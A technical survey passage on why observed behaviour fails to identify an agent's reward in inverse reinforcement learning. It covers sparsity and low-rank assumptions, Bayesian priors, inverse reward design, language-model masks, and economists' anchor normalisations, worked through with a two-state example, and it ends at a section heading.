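The first IRL algorithms used simplicity to choose between rewards. The linear program in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* chooses the reward with the largest gap in quality between the agent's action and the next best action. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it also caps the size of the rewards so that the gap can't grow without limit, and subtracts a penalty from the gap equal to λ times the L1 norm of the rewards (the sum of their absolute values). This λ is a setting of the learner, unrelated to the agent's temperature. A higher λ tends to leave fewer states with a nonzero reward.

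The three-state world in which an optimal agent can move anywhere shows how much these settings decide. The agent goes to s1 and stays there. At γ = 0.9, the gap in every state is 0.9 times the difference between r(s1) and the larger of r(s2) and r(s3). If we add up the gaps over the three states and require every reward to lie between −1 and 1, the learner's answer depends on λ as follows:

- Below 1.35, it is 1 for s1 and −1 for each of the other states.
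- Between 1.35 and 2.7, it is 1 for s1 and 0 for the others.
- Above 2.7, it is 0 everywhere, the kind of degenerate answer that the rule was meant to avoid.

The agent's behaviour is the same throughout. An agent with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 also behaves this way, but the rule never returns a reward like that, because a close second best makes the gap small. Preferring a wide margin assumes that the alternatives were much worse than what the agent did, but people often choose between options they like almost equally.

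For a noisy agent with a known temperature, the margin rule cannot distinguish between the rewards that fit. The log-odds of two actions fix the difference in their Q-values, so all these rewards have the same margins. The L1 norm can still distinguish them. In the two-state world, the reward with the smallest L1 norm that produces the behaviour of A and B is reward D in the table, which gives 0.474 for staying in s1 and −0.474 for staying in s2. A learner that minimised the L1 norm would therefore choose D, which is wrong whether the agent's reward is A or B.

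### Rewards that rarely change

A reward can also be simple in the sense that it rarely changes over time. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay consider an agent with a deadline whose reward may change at every step. Their example is an agent that explores for a while, gets thirsty and heads for water, then goes home. With 25 states and 50 steps, the reward has 1,250 free parameters, one for each state at each step. They assume that the reward changes as few times as possible.

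Finding the sparsest solution to a set of linear equations is hard in general, but here an efficient algorithm finds the exact minimum. It works backwards from the deadline:

1. Find the longest final stretch of steps that one constant reward can explain. Testing a stretch means checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution. If a stretch passes, so does every shorter one with the same end, so the algorithm can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible starting points.
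2. Pick any constant reward that explains this stretch, and calculate the value of each state at its start.
3. Treat those values as the final payoff for the steps before, and repeat until the whole period is covered.

Greedy algorithms like this can go wrong when an early choice spoils later ones. In this case, the reward picked for one stretch sets the final payoff for the stretch before it, and an unlucky pick might make that earlier stretch shorter than it could have been. The proof has to exclude this. Suppose a constant reward explains a stretch with one final payoff, and let Δ be that payoff minus another one. Adding γE[Δ(s')] − Δ(s) to the reward at every step, and subtracting Δ from the value of every state, gives an explanation with the other payoff. The added term is the same at every step, so the new reward is constant too. (The printed proof changes only the last step's reward,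 which would introduce a switch, but this correction preserves the result.)

The algorithm's previous choices therefore don't affect how far back a stretch can reach. Counting from the end, each of the algorithm's stretches starts at least as early as the corresponding stretch in any other explanation, so no other explanation can cover the whole period with fewer stretches.

When policies are estimated, sampling error would make almost every step look like a switch. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay therefore let each log-probability vary within a confidence band and look for the fewest switches consistent with some policy inside the bands. They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, 50 steps and five switches at random times, using ten random reward functions. To score the recovered stretches, they used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for random guesses.

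| Data | Switches found (true number: 5) | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 4,000,000 trajectories | 4.8 | 0.968 |
| 1,000,000 trajectories | 3.5 | 0.726 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 1.1 | 0.393 |

The algorithm never overestimated the number of switches. As long as the true policy lies inside the bands, the true reward remains a possible explanation, so the minimum number of switches can't exceed the true number. With little data, the bands are wide enough for a constant reward to fit a period in which the true reward changed several times.

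Eight million trajectories is a lot for a grid with 25 cells, but the learner has to estimate a separate policy for each step. If the agent's visits were spread evenly across the cells, 200,000 trajectories would give only 8,000 observations for each cell and step. At the experiment's 99.99% confidence level, the band for the log-probability of an action with probability 0.2 would then be about ±0.14. With eight million trajectories, it would shrink to about ±0.02. Few studies of people or animals could collect that much data about a reward that changes over time.

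### Fewest switches is not the same as identified

The proof shows that no explanation has fewer switches than the algorithm's answer, but it doesn't rule out other explanations with equally few switches, or a true reward with more.

In the two-state world, the true reward can have more switches than are needed to explain the behaviour. Suppose an agent has reward A until its last step, and A + B on the last step. With γ = 0.9, it goes to s1 with probability 0.711 at every step. Reward B explains this with no switches, so the algorithm picks a constant reward and misses the change. With γ = 0.5, an agent with reward B would still go to s1 with probability 0.711 at every step, but the true agent's probability falls to 0.622 at every step except the last.

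Even if the true reward has the fewest possible switches, the time of a switch can be ambiguous. For example, an agent in the two-state world might go to s1 with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.711 at every later step, whichever state it is in. If there are at least three steps, no constant reward explains this behaviour, but a reward with one switch does, and the switch can come after either the first or the second step. The algorithm returns the earlier time because it makes the final stretch of constant reward as long as possible.

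Once the switch times are fixed, the learner can use the finite-horizon rank test of Cao and colleagues to check whether behaviour identifies the reward within a stretch, provided the final payoff for that stretch is known. For the last stretch, the final payoff is zero. If behaviour identifies the reward there, it also identifies the values at the start of that stretch up to a constant, and those values are the final payoff for the stretch before. If each stretch passes the test, the learner can work backwards and identify the reward in all of them, up to a separate constant for each.

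A single stretch that lasts only one step can break this chain. It leaves one number per state undetermined, and these numbers enter the final payoff of the preceding stretch. By the shaping argument in the proof, each choice of these numbers gives the preceding stretch a different constant reward that fits equally well. A brief change near the deadline can therefore make the rewards in all earlier stretches ambiguous. Step 2 of the algorithm picks any reward that fits, so it does not detect the ambiguity. Running the earlier test by Shehab and colleagues on every stretch, and on alternative switch times, would show how much of the answer comes from the data.

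### A few unknown features

A reward that changes at every step can still be simple if it always combines the same few features. For example, a thirsty agent's reward might be a weighted sum of "at home" and "at the water", with weights that drift over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay assume that the designer doesn't know the features, or even how many there are.

The rewards can be written as a matrix with one column for each time step. If K features are enough to describe the rewards, every column is a weighted sum of the same K vectors, so the rank of the matrix is at most K. The learner therefore looks for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the policy. This problem is also hard, and here there is no efficient exact algorithm. Instead, the learner minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so the nuclear norm is related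 to the rank as the L1 norm is to the number of nonzero entries. The nuclear norm is convex, so it can be minimised efficiently, but it also penalises large rewards, and the matrix that minimises it may not have the lowest rank.

A low rank does not identify the features, because any two independent mixtures of "at home" and "at the water" span the same rewards as the original pair. To check the recovered features against the true ones, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay had to align the two sets and then ignore differences in scale and offset. The features matched closely after this alignment, but a learner that doesn't know the true features couldn't align them this way.

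The rewards themselves also remain ambiguous in the two-state world. For an agent that goes to s1 with probability 0.711 at every step, reward B gives a rank-one matrix. So does a feature worth 1 for being in s1 plus 1 for moving there, if its weights are 0.9 at the last step, 0.09 at the step before, 0.819 at the step before that, and so on. We can construct such weights for any ratio between the values of being in s1 and moving there, so infinitely many rank-one matrices fit the agent's behaviour. The fewest-switches rule does better in this example because, of these rewards, only B stays constant over time.

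Shehab, Tercan and Ozay also tested whether the low-rank rewards transfer to new environments. They learnt the rewards from the exact policy on an open grid, then computed the best policies for a grid with added walls and for one with sticky cells, where the agent stays put with probability 0.8 whatever action it takes. The scores are log-likelihoods of trajectories from an agent with the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

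| Policy in the new grid | Added walls | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with a constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The low-rank reward came close to the best possible score in both grids. With added walls, both rival methods did worse than an agent that kept its old policy. Maximum-entropy IRL was given the true features, but it assumed a constant reward while the real weights were drifting. The low-rank learner had the advantage of a true assumption, since the reward in the experiment was a mixture of two features. The result is evidence that the method works when its assumption holds, for one kind of reward on small grids.

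### Simple in which language?

Sparsity, few switches and low rank are specific measures of simplicity. A more general one is description length, the length of the shortest program that produces the reward. Skalse and Abate sketch an argument from simplicity that could work for any such measure. Suppose the true reward probably has low complexity, and the learner returns a low-complexity reward whenever one fits the behaviour. Then the learnt reward is probably close to the true one, as long as the behaviour leaves little ambiguity among the low-complexity rewards.

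That last condition is the hard one to meet, because rewards with the same behaviour can have equally short descriptions. "1 for each step in s1" (reward A) and "0.9 for each move to s1" (reward B) are about as simple as rewards can be. Which is shorter depends on the language used to describe them. If the language has a word for the agent's current state but describes actions as "stay" and "switch", A is short and B becomes "0.9 for staying in s1 or switching in s2". If it instead names actions by their destination and can express the current state only through the previous action, B is shorter. For any reward that fits the behaviour, we can design a language that names it with one symbol.

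Even the number of nonzero entries depends on this kind of choice. Reward A has two nonzero entries if we list state-action pairs but only one if we list states. Subtracting 1 from a reward that is 1 almost everywhere makes it sparse without changing what the agent wants.

The usual reply is that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. A program in one language can run in another through a translator, so switching languages changes every description length by at most the translator's length. A reward with thousands of arbitrary numbers therefore has a long description in any reasonable language, and a learner can reasonably rank it below one that takes a line to state. But the descriptions of A and B differ by only a few symbols, far less than the length of a translator, so this bound doesn't settle which of them is simpler.

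In ordinary prediction, this hardly matters in the long run, because enough data will distinguish two theories that make different predictions, whichever is shorter. But behaviour at γ = 0.9 never distinguishes A from B, so a learner whose language favours A will still favour A after a million observations, even if the agent's reward is B.

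## What does a prior distribution add?

A designer may suspect, without being sure, that the agent cares more about being in s1 than about moving there. Deleting "moving to s1" from the list of features would overstate this suspicion, while keeping the feature would ignore it. A Bayesian learner can express the suspicion as a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions. The learner then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the agent's observed behaviour, which gives an updated distribution called the posterior.

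Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known temperature. Each candidate reward R gives every action a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices gives the likelihood p(data|R), and

p(R|data) = p(data|R) p(R) / p(data).

Their printed formula for the posterior omits the term that makes the action probabilities in each state sum to one. An implementation has to include this term because it depends on the reward. Adding 1 to the reward everywhere raises every Q-value by 10 at γ = 0.9 but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Without the term, at temperature 1, this addition would multiply the reward's apparent likelihood by e^10 for each observed choice.

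Ramachandran and Amir match the prior to the task. They suggest a uniform prior if the designer knows nothing about the rewards, a normal or Laplace prior if most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior with peaks at both extremes if a few states are goals. For adventure games they used a prior that correlates the rewards of neighbouring states, since whether a door is locked stops mattering once the agent has the treasure.

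### The odds that data can't change

Suppose that R1 and R2 belong to the same ambiguity class. They give every action the same probability, so every possible record of behaviour has the same likelihood under both. Dividing one posterior by the other cancels the likelihood:

p(R1|data) / p(R2|data) = p(R1) / p(R2).

If rewards A and B are in the same ambiguity class, a designer who thinks A is three times as probable as B before watching the agent must still think so after a million choices. Data can make the whole class more or less probable, but it multiplies the probability of every member by the same factor.

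A designer can't avoid the issue by using a flat prior, which Ramachandran and Amir suggest for anyone who doesn't want to limit the size of the rewards. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change the likelihood, so the likelihood is the same along an infinitely long line of reward functions. A flat prior gives this line infinite total weight, so no posterior distribution exists.

### Three priors and one record of behaviour

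Take the two features that collide in the two-state world, with weight w1 for "in s1" and w2 for "moving to s1". The agent's log-odds of going to s1 are 0.9, so the learner knows that 0.9w1 + w2 = 0.9. Suppose the prior for each weight is an independent normal distribution with mean zero. Only the variances differ between the three designers in this table:

| Prior variances of w1 and w2 | Posterior means of w1 and w2 | Chance of "go to s1" at γ = 0.5, from the posterior means | 95% range for that chance |
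|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 to 0.79 |
| 100 and 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.80 |
| 1 and 100 | 0.01 and 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.84 |

All three designers have seen the same behaviour, and their posteriors all reproduce it exactly. But the second designer has almost recovered reward A, while the third has almost recovered reward B.

Before any observations, the log-odds have variance 0.81σ1² + σ2², where σ1² and σ2² are the prior variances of the two weights. The posterior means divide the observed 0.9 between the features according to their shares of this variance. A high prior variance therefore gives a feature most of the credit for the behaviour, because the designer considered large weights on it plausible, even if the designer meant the variance only to express ignorance about that feature.

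More data make the log-odds more precise but hardly affect the uncertainty about the weights. With both prior variances equal to 1, the standard deviations are roughly:

| Observed choices | Uncertainty about 0.9w1 + w2 | Uncertainty about w1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.345 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.218 | 0.751 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.743 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.743 |

The learner's observations don't identify the direction in which w1 rises by 1 while w2 falls by 0.9. If the two weights have equal prior variances, the posterior along this direction equals the prior, however many choices the learner observes. The uncertainty about w1 falls from 1 to 0.743 only because w1 also affects the log-odds.

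A Bayesian learner reports this remaining uncertainty, whereas a learner that returns only the sparsest reward does not show that other rewards fit the behaviour. But the width of the reported range also depends on the prior. A designer who halved both prior standard deviations would get a range about half as wide without learning anything more about the agent.

### One reward from a whole distribution

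Many applications need a single reward, and different summaries of the same posterior can give different rewards. Suppose both weights have Laplace priors of scale 1, which penalise the sum of their absolute values. The most probable reward that fits the behaviour is then B, with weights 0 and 0.9, while the posterior mean has weights 0.47 and 0.48. At γ = 0.5, the predicted probability that the agent goes to s1 is 0.711 under B and 0.671 under the posterior mean.

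Ramachandran and Amir proved that the linear program in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the agent is optimal and its policy is fully known. They prefer the posterior mean because, when a posterior has several peaks, little of its probability may lie near the highest. In their tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the mean was closer to the true reward than the linear program's answer. The true rewards in these tests were independent across states, as they are under the prior.

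A good reason to act on the posterior mean reward is that a policy optimal for it has the smallest expected loss. In a given environment, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its expected value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir state this result for many ways of combining the losses in different states, but their proof supports it only when the losses are added. The result also holds in a new environment, although the mean still depends on the prior.

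Calculating the mean is hard because each candidate reward requires solving the environment again. Ramachandran and Amir take a random walk through the space of rewards and update the optimal policy only when a step changes it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an attempt to make Bayesian IRL practical for larger problems. Its stated aims are to find policies that remain good across the posterior and to choose demonstrations that reduce uncertainty where it matters.

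### Being right with high probability

A prior can justify restricting the candidates to a set that probably contains the true reward. Skalse and Abate generalise their argument about simple rewards by supposing that the true reward comes from a known distribution and choosing a set of likely rewards, R-hat, that contains it with probability at least 1 − δ. If rewards in R-hat that produce the same behaviour are always equivalent for the intended use, a learner with the right behavioural model can succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, provided it returns a member of R-hat that fits the data whenever one exists.

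For example, suppose that 95% of agents have reward A and 5% have reward B. Let R-hat contain only A. A learner that returns A after seeing the usual behaviour is right for 95% of agents. A learner that may return any reward that fits could still return C every time. The posterior mean also breaks the condition, since it assigns a reward of 0.95 to each step in s1 and 0.045 to each move there, and no agent has this reward. Its forecast for γ = 0.5 is only slightly off, at 0.627 instead of 0.622, but Skalse and Abate's guarantee doesn't cover it.

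The guarantee holds on average over agents, but the learner can still be wrong about most agents that show a particular behaviour. Suppose instead that 95% of agents have reward A, 1% have twice reward A and 4% have twice reward B. The set containing A and 2A then has a probability of 96%. But when an agent goes to s1 with probability 0.858, a learner restricted to this set returns 2A, which is right for only one in five of the agents that behave this way.

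For exact identification, the likely set must contain at most one reward from each ambiguity class. Under the normal priors above, every such set has probability zero, because it contains at most one point from each line of equivalent rewards. So either the prior must put positive probability on a thin set, such as the state-only or sparse rewards, or the designer must accept approximate answers. For example, if w2 has a prior standard deviation of 0.01, it lies within 0.02 of zero with probability 0.95. If two rewards with w2 in that range produce the same behaviour at γ = 0.9, their forecasts for γ = 0.5 differ by less than half a percentage point.

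### Learning the prior from other agents

If the answer depends so heavily on the prior, the prior should itself be based on evidence, which can come from other agents or tasks. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each task's reward comes from a common but unknown distribution. The learner puts a prior on this distribution and estimates it together with the individual rewards. For example, after observing nine people, the learner uses what it has learned about them in its prior for the tenth.

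Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf try two models of behaviour. In one, the agents are Boltzmann-rational with unknown temperatures, and the rewards of all states are non-negative and sum to one, which fixes their scale. In the other, the designer specifies only how far from optimal the demonstrations are likely to be. They consider this more natural to specify than a formula for mistakes.

Observing a large population doesn't necessarily solve the identification problem. Suppose the weights w1 and w2 vary independently between agents, with unknown variances σ1² and σ2², and every agent has γ = 0.9. The learner can measure the variance of the log-odds across agents, which is 0.81σ1² + σ2². A value of 1.81 fits variances of 1 and 1, but also about 2.23 and 0, or 0 and 1.81. The learner needs a prior over populations to choose between these, just as it needs a prior over reward functions to choose between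 those that fit a single agent's behaviour.

The learner can infer much more from the population if the agents differ in patience. For agents with γ = 0.5, the variance of the log-odds is 0.25σ1² + σ2². If the learner finds a variance of 1.81 in the patient group and 1.25 in the impatient group, σ1² and σ2² must both be 1. The method of Cao and colleagues requires two policies that come from the same reward, but here no agent has to appear in both groups. However, the two groups must have the same distribution of preferences, and people who differ in patience may well differ in other ways. Even a correct prior leaves the uncertainty about any one agent's w1 at 0.743.

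Agents may also fall into distinct types. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of types grow with the data instead of being fixed in advance. This can separate agents that behave differently, but agents with rewards A and B would still end up in one group if the learner saw both at γ = 0.9.

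### Treating a designer's reward as evidence

Engineers often write a reward function that is slightly wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this reward, which they call a proxy, as evidence about what the engineer wants. They assume that an engineer is more likely to write a given proxy if it leads to behaviour that scores well under the true reward in the environment the engineer had in mind. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior over the true reward.

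Suppose an engineer writes reward B for the two-state world at γ = 0.9. Someone who wanted A would have been as likely to write B as someone who wanted B, because A and B rank all behaviour in that world the same way. The posterior odds between A and B therefore equal the prior odds. Leaving the odds unchanged is sensible if engineers check only how the agent behaves, but it discards information if they think carefully about the reward itself.

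The method is most useful when something is missing from the original environment. An engineer who tests a robot on grass and gravel may give water a weight of zero because there was none. Every weight for water fits this choice equally well, so the learner's uncertainty about water stays as wide as the prior made it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires nothing of the true rewards except a prior and a feasible way to approximate the posterior, so the designer still has to choose how wide that prior is.

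A robot can respond to this uncertainty by avoiding water. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to calculate such a cautious policy, including maximising the worst reward among samples from the posterior. Another is to compare each state's reward with the reward at a chosen reference point. This helps because sampled rewards that differ only by a constant can look far apart even though they represent the same preferences.

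A hand-written reward can also be a starting point for learning. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learnt correction to a "prior reward", which may come from a designer, a language model or earlier IRL. The correction can have strange effects in directions that behaviour does not identify. If the starting guess in the two-state world is twice reward A, the smallest correction to the two weights that fits the observed behaviour gives 1.55 for each step in s1 and −0.50 for each move to s1. This penalty appears because the correction lowers both weights, although neither the guess nor the data contained any sign that the agent dislikes moving to s1.

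### Asking a language model what matters

A language model can supply background knowledge that a designer would otherwise have to write down. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this in *Masked IRL* (2025) on a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state should affect the reward.

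A hard mask deletes the numbers that GPT-4o marked as irrelevant, which amounts to giving any reward that depends on them a prior probability of zero. Hwang and colleagues prefer a soft mask. During training they add noise to each of these numbers and penalise the reward model if its output changes. The penalty works like a prior that makes dependence on these numbers improbable but not impossible, so clear evidence from demonstrations can outweigh it.

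This difference mattered because the language model's masks contained mistakes. Hard masking performed poorly with these masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, but soft masking still beat a model that used the instruction only as an extra input. The other model needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match soft masking. On a real robot, the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 45% smaller with the soft-mask reward than with the other model's reward, and 59% smaller when the masks were perfect.

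People also give vague instructions, such as "Stay away". Hwang and colleagues had GPT-5 infer what the person was avoiding by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76% of the time. Clarifying the instruction raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53% to 71%. The share of relevant numbers that the mask included fell from 91% to 88%, although the caption to these results reports an improvement in every measure. For identification, leaving out a relevant number is worse than including an irrelevant one, which only adds ambiguity that further demonstrations may remove.

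Demonstrations can't correct a bad mask, hard or soft, where two rewards explain the behaviour equally well.

Language models can also write whole reward functions. *GRACE* (2025) uses one to search for reward functions, written as code, that distinguish expert demonstrations from negative examples. Some of the recovered rewards were accurate but hard for a new agent to learn from, so the method also uses the language model to add shaping terms. If these are true potential shaping terms, they change the reward to make training easier but keep it in the same ambiguity class. The resulting code may then be useful for training even if it poorly describes what the expert wanted.

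### Averaging over what remains

Even with these restrictions, several rewards usually still fit the behaviour. Most algorithms return one of them and use it as if it were the true reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes averaging over a bounded subset of the rewards that fit when the designer has no further information.

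They first show that the standard uninformative prior does contain information. It makes all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely, which makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others. Suppose we draw the four state-action rewards in the two-state world independently from this range, with γ = 0.9. "Always go to s1" and "always go to s2" are each optimal 34% of the time, "always switch" 29% of the time, and "always stay" only 3% of the time. "Always stay" is optimal only if the two rewards for staying are almost equal, since otherwise the agent would do better to move to the state with the higher reward for staying and remain there.

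Lazzati and Metelli replace this with a prior that limits the values of states and the advantages of actions, rather than the rewards directly. For a noisy agent, all policies that give every action at least some minimum probability are then equally likely. The average of the rewards that fit, which they call the centroid, also has a simple formula, which for an MCE agent is log π(a|s) up to scaling and an added constant. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the free state values are as likely to be positive as negative under this prior, so they average to zero.

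In the two-state world, this reward is B minus a constant. Taking the supposedly neutral average therefore decides whether the agent is said to like being in s1 or moving there. The same thing happens in every environment. If the reward is λ log π(a|s), every state has value zero for an MCE agent, so the agent has no reason to prefer one destination to another. It repeats its old policy under any transition probabilities and any discount factor.

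Lazzati and Metelli plan with the centroid for an optimal agent, not a noisy one, but they observe a similar tendency. In a grid where the new environment reversed the arrow actions, the resulting policies repeated the demonstrated actions as far as possible. This is reasonable if the expert liked those actions, but wrong if the expert pressed "right" to reach something on the right, since "right" now moves the agent left. They don't claim that real rewards follow their prior, and they note that its even treatment of policies may not carry over to a new environment.

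Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of candidate rewards before averaging over it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal. Each limit constrains the reward, and a new demonstrator helps only by ruling out rewards that the others allowed. No demonstrator can rule out a constant reward, so the method still needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards, and it uses one related to the centroid.

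### Guarding against the worst case

A learner can also choose the answer whose largest possible error, across all the rewards that fit the data, is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) take this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest values that the data allow, m and M. The midpoint, (M + m)/2, has the smallest worst-case error, which is (M − m)/2.

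In the paper's example, a simulated person called Alice likes or dislikes three kinds of objects on a road. The learner uses six pieces of feedback from her to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The feedback allows any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimates the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by up to 0.82. The true value was 0.39. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because Rob-ReL's possible error is larger than its estimate, the feedback doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers.

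This approach needs no prior, but it needs limits on the rewards. With the earlier limits of 0 and 1 in the two-state world, the advantage of s1 at γ = 0.5 is between 0.50 and 0.92, so the safest estimate is 0.71, with an error of at most 0.21. With limits of −1 and 1, the estimate is the same but the maximum error doubles to 0.42.

Minimising the average loss and minimising the worst-case loss can lead to different actions. Suppose that only rewards A and C remain possible and a robot must act for the agent at γ = 0.5. Going to s1 gains 0.5 per step under A and loses 0.3 under C. If A and C are equally probable, the robot does best on average by always going to s1. Its expected loss compared with knowing the true reward is then 0.15 per step, but its loss is 0.3 if C is the true reward. If it instead goes to s1 with probability 0.625, it loses 0.1875 per step under either reward. This average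 loss is higher, but the choice doesn't require justifying the assumption that A and C are equally probable.

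## What do economists assume to recover preferences from choices?

Economists were inferring rewards from behaviour more than a decade before Russell posed the problem for machine learning. They usually deal with the ambiguity by fixing part of the reward in advance, in what they call a dynamic discrete choice model. The classic example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses. In each period, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. Running costs depended on the engine's mileage, and replacing it was expensive but reset the mileage to zero. Rust inferred these costs from the mileages at which Zurcher replaced engines.

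Zurcher didn't always replace engines at the same mileage. To explain this, Rust assumed that Zurcher chose optimally but knew things that weren't in the data. Rust modelled these as a random extra payoff, or shock, for each action. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale λ, the choice probabilities are exactly those of an MCE agent with temperature λ. Kang proves this equivalence. An agent tends to choose an action when that action's shock is favourable, so the shock to action a, averaged over the times the agent chooses it, is −λ log π(a|s). Averaging this over the agent's choices gives λ times the entropy, which is the MCE agent's bonus. The two models explain the randomness differently, but they predict the same choices, so we can't tell them apart from states and actions alone.

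Economists therefore face the same ambiguity, with one undetermined number for each state. Rust described the problem in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar analysed it in detail in 2002.

### Fixing one reward in every state

Economists usually choose one action in each state, called the anchor action, and assume that its reward is known. Most set it to zero. This adds |S| assumptions, as many as there are undetermined numbers, and always gives a unique reward.

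To see why, write a_s for the anchor action in state s and k(s) for its assumed reward. Applying Cao and colleagues' formula to the anchor action and rearranging gives

v(s) = k(s) − λ log π(a_s|s) + γE[v(s')|s,a_s].

These are |S| linear equations in the |S| unknown values. They have the same form as the equations for the value of a policy that always takes the anchor action, so they have exactly one solution for any γ below 1. The formula then gives every other reward from v.

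The state-only assumption needed a rank condition to give a unique reward, and some policies contradicted it. An anchor needs no such condition and fits every policy that gives each action some probability. This is convenient, but it means the observed choices can never contradict an anchor.

Suppose the agent in the two-state world has reward A, and an economist assumes that "go to s2" has zero reward in both states. The agent chooses this action with probability 0.289 in both states, so each state's value satisfies v(s) = 1.241 + 0.9v(s2), which gives both states the value 12.41. Because the values are equal, the whole advantage of going to s1 must come from an immediate reward of 0.9, which is reward B. This is the wrong reward, because under reward A "go to s2" pays 1 in s1 and 0 in s2. The inferred reward reproduces the policy exactly at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.5 it predicts that the agent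 goes to s1 with probability 0.711, when the correct probability is 0.622.

Other anchors give other rewards:

| Action with its reward set to zero | Inferred reward | Chance of "go to s1", γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to s2 | 0.9 for each move to s1 | 0.711 |
| Go to s1 | −0.9 for each move to s2 | 0.711 |
| Switch to the other state | 0.474 for staying in s1, −0.474 for staying in s2 | 0.671 |
| Stay | 9 for moving from s2 to s1, −9 for moving from s1 to s2 | 0.989 |

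All four rewards fit the behaviour at γ = 0.9, and all four forecasts are wrong for an agent with reward A.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that any set of restrictions that leaves only one candidate reward function amounts to choosing the rewards of an anchor action. Rust, for example, assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage, and set the running cost of a new engine to zero. Together, these assumptions fix one number for each mileage. The first is false if the old engine's resale value depends on its mileage, because the cost of replacing it then varies too.

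### Predictions that don't depend on the anchor

A wrong anchor does no harm if every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out when this happens for almost any counterfactual, which is economists' term for a prediction about behaviour after a change to the agent's payoffs, actions or environment. Their condition follows the same logic as the test on differences. Any two rewards that fit the original behaviour will produce the same behaviour as each other after the change if the change turns their difference into a shaping term for the new situation.

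Several common changes pass this test:

- **Adding a known amount to some rewards.** The difference between the two rewards stays the same. If the agent in the two-state world receives an extra 0.5 for each move to s1, its probability of going there rises to 0.802 under every reward that fits.
- **Multiplying all rewards by the same number.** The difference is multiplied too, and is still a shaping term.
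- **Removing an action.** The difference is still a shaping term for the actions that remain, as long as they lead to the same states as before.

Behaviour usually doesn't identify how an agent would respond to a policy that changes only some rewards by a percentage. Suppose a policy doubles whatever the agent receives for going to s1. If the economist inferred a reward of 0.9 for each move to s1, the predicted probability of that move rises from 0.711 to 0.858. If the economist set that reward to zero and inferred a penalty of 0.9 for each move to s2, the prediction stays at 0.711, because doubling zero changes nothing. The two reward functions differ only by a constant, which would not affect the prediction if the discount factor or the transition probabilities changed instead.

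Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, compares this to temperature. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and less than 4% in Kelvin, because each scale puts zero at a different temperature. The same problem can affect Rust's own prediction of how often Zurcher would replace engines if replacements cost more. The anchor doesn't matter if the cost rises by a known amount, but if it rises by 10%, as it might when wages go up, the prediction depends on how high the cost was assumed to be.

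Predicting welfare is harder than predicting behaviour. Doubling every reward leads to the same behaviour under the two rewards just compared. But it raises the agent's expected discounted total, including the shocks, by 7.1 if the agent earns 0.9 for each move to s1, and lowers it by 1.9 if the agent loses 0.9 for each move to s2. An economist who relied on the anchor could therefore report a loss as a gain. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that when the change instead adds known amounts to the rewards, its effect on welfare doesn't depend on the anchor either.

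Even known additions to payoffs can fail when several agents respond to each other. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that a firm reacts to its rivals' choice probabilities much as it reacts to transition probabilities. A subsidy for every firm in a market changes each firm's environment as well as its payoff, because its rivals behave differently.

### Crops and market entry

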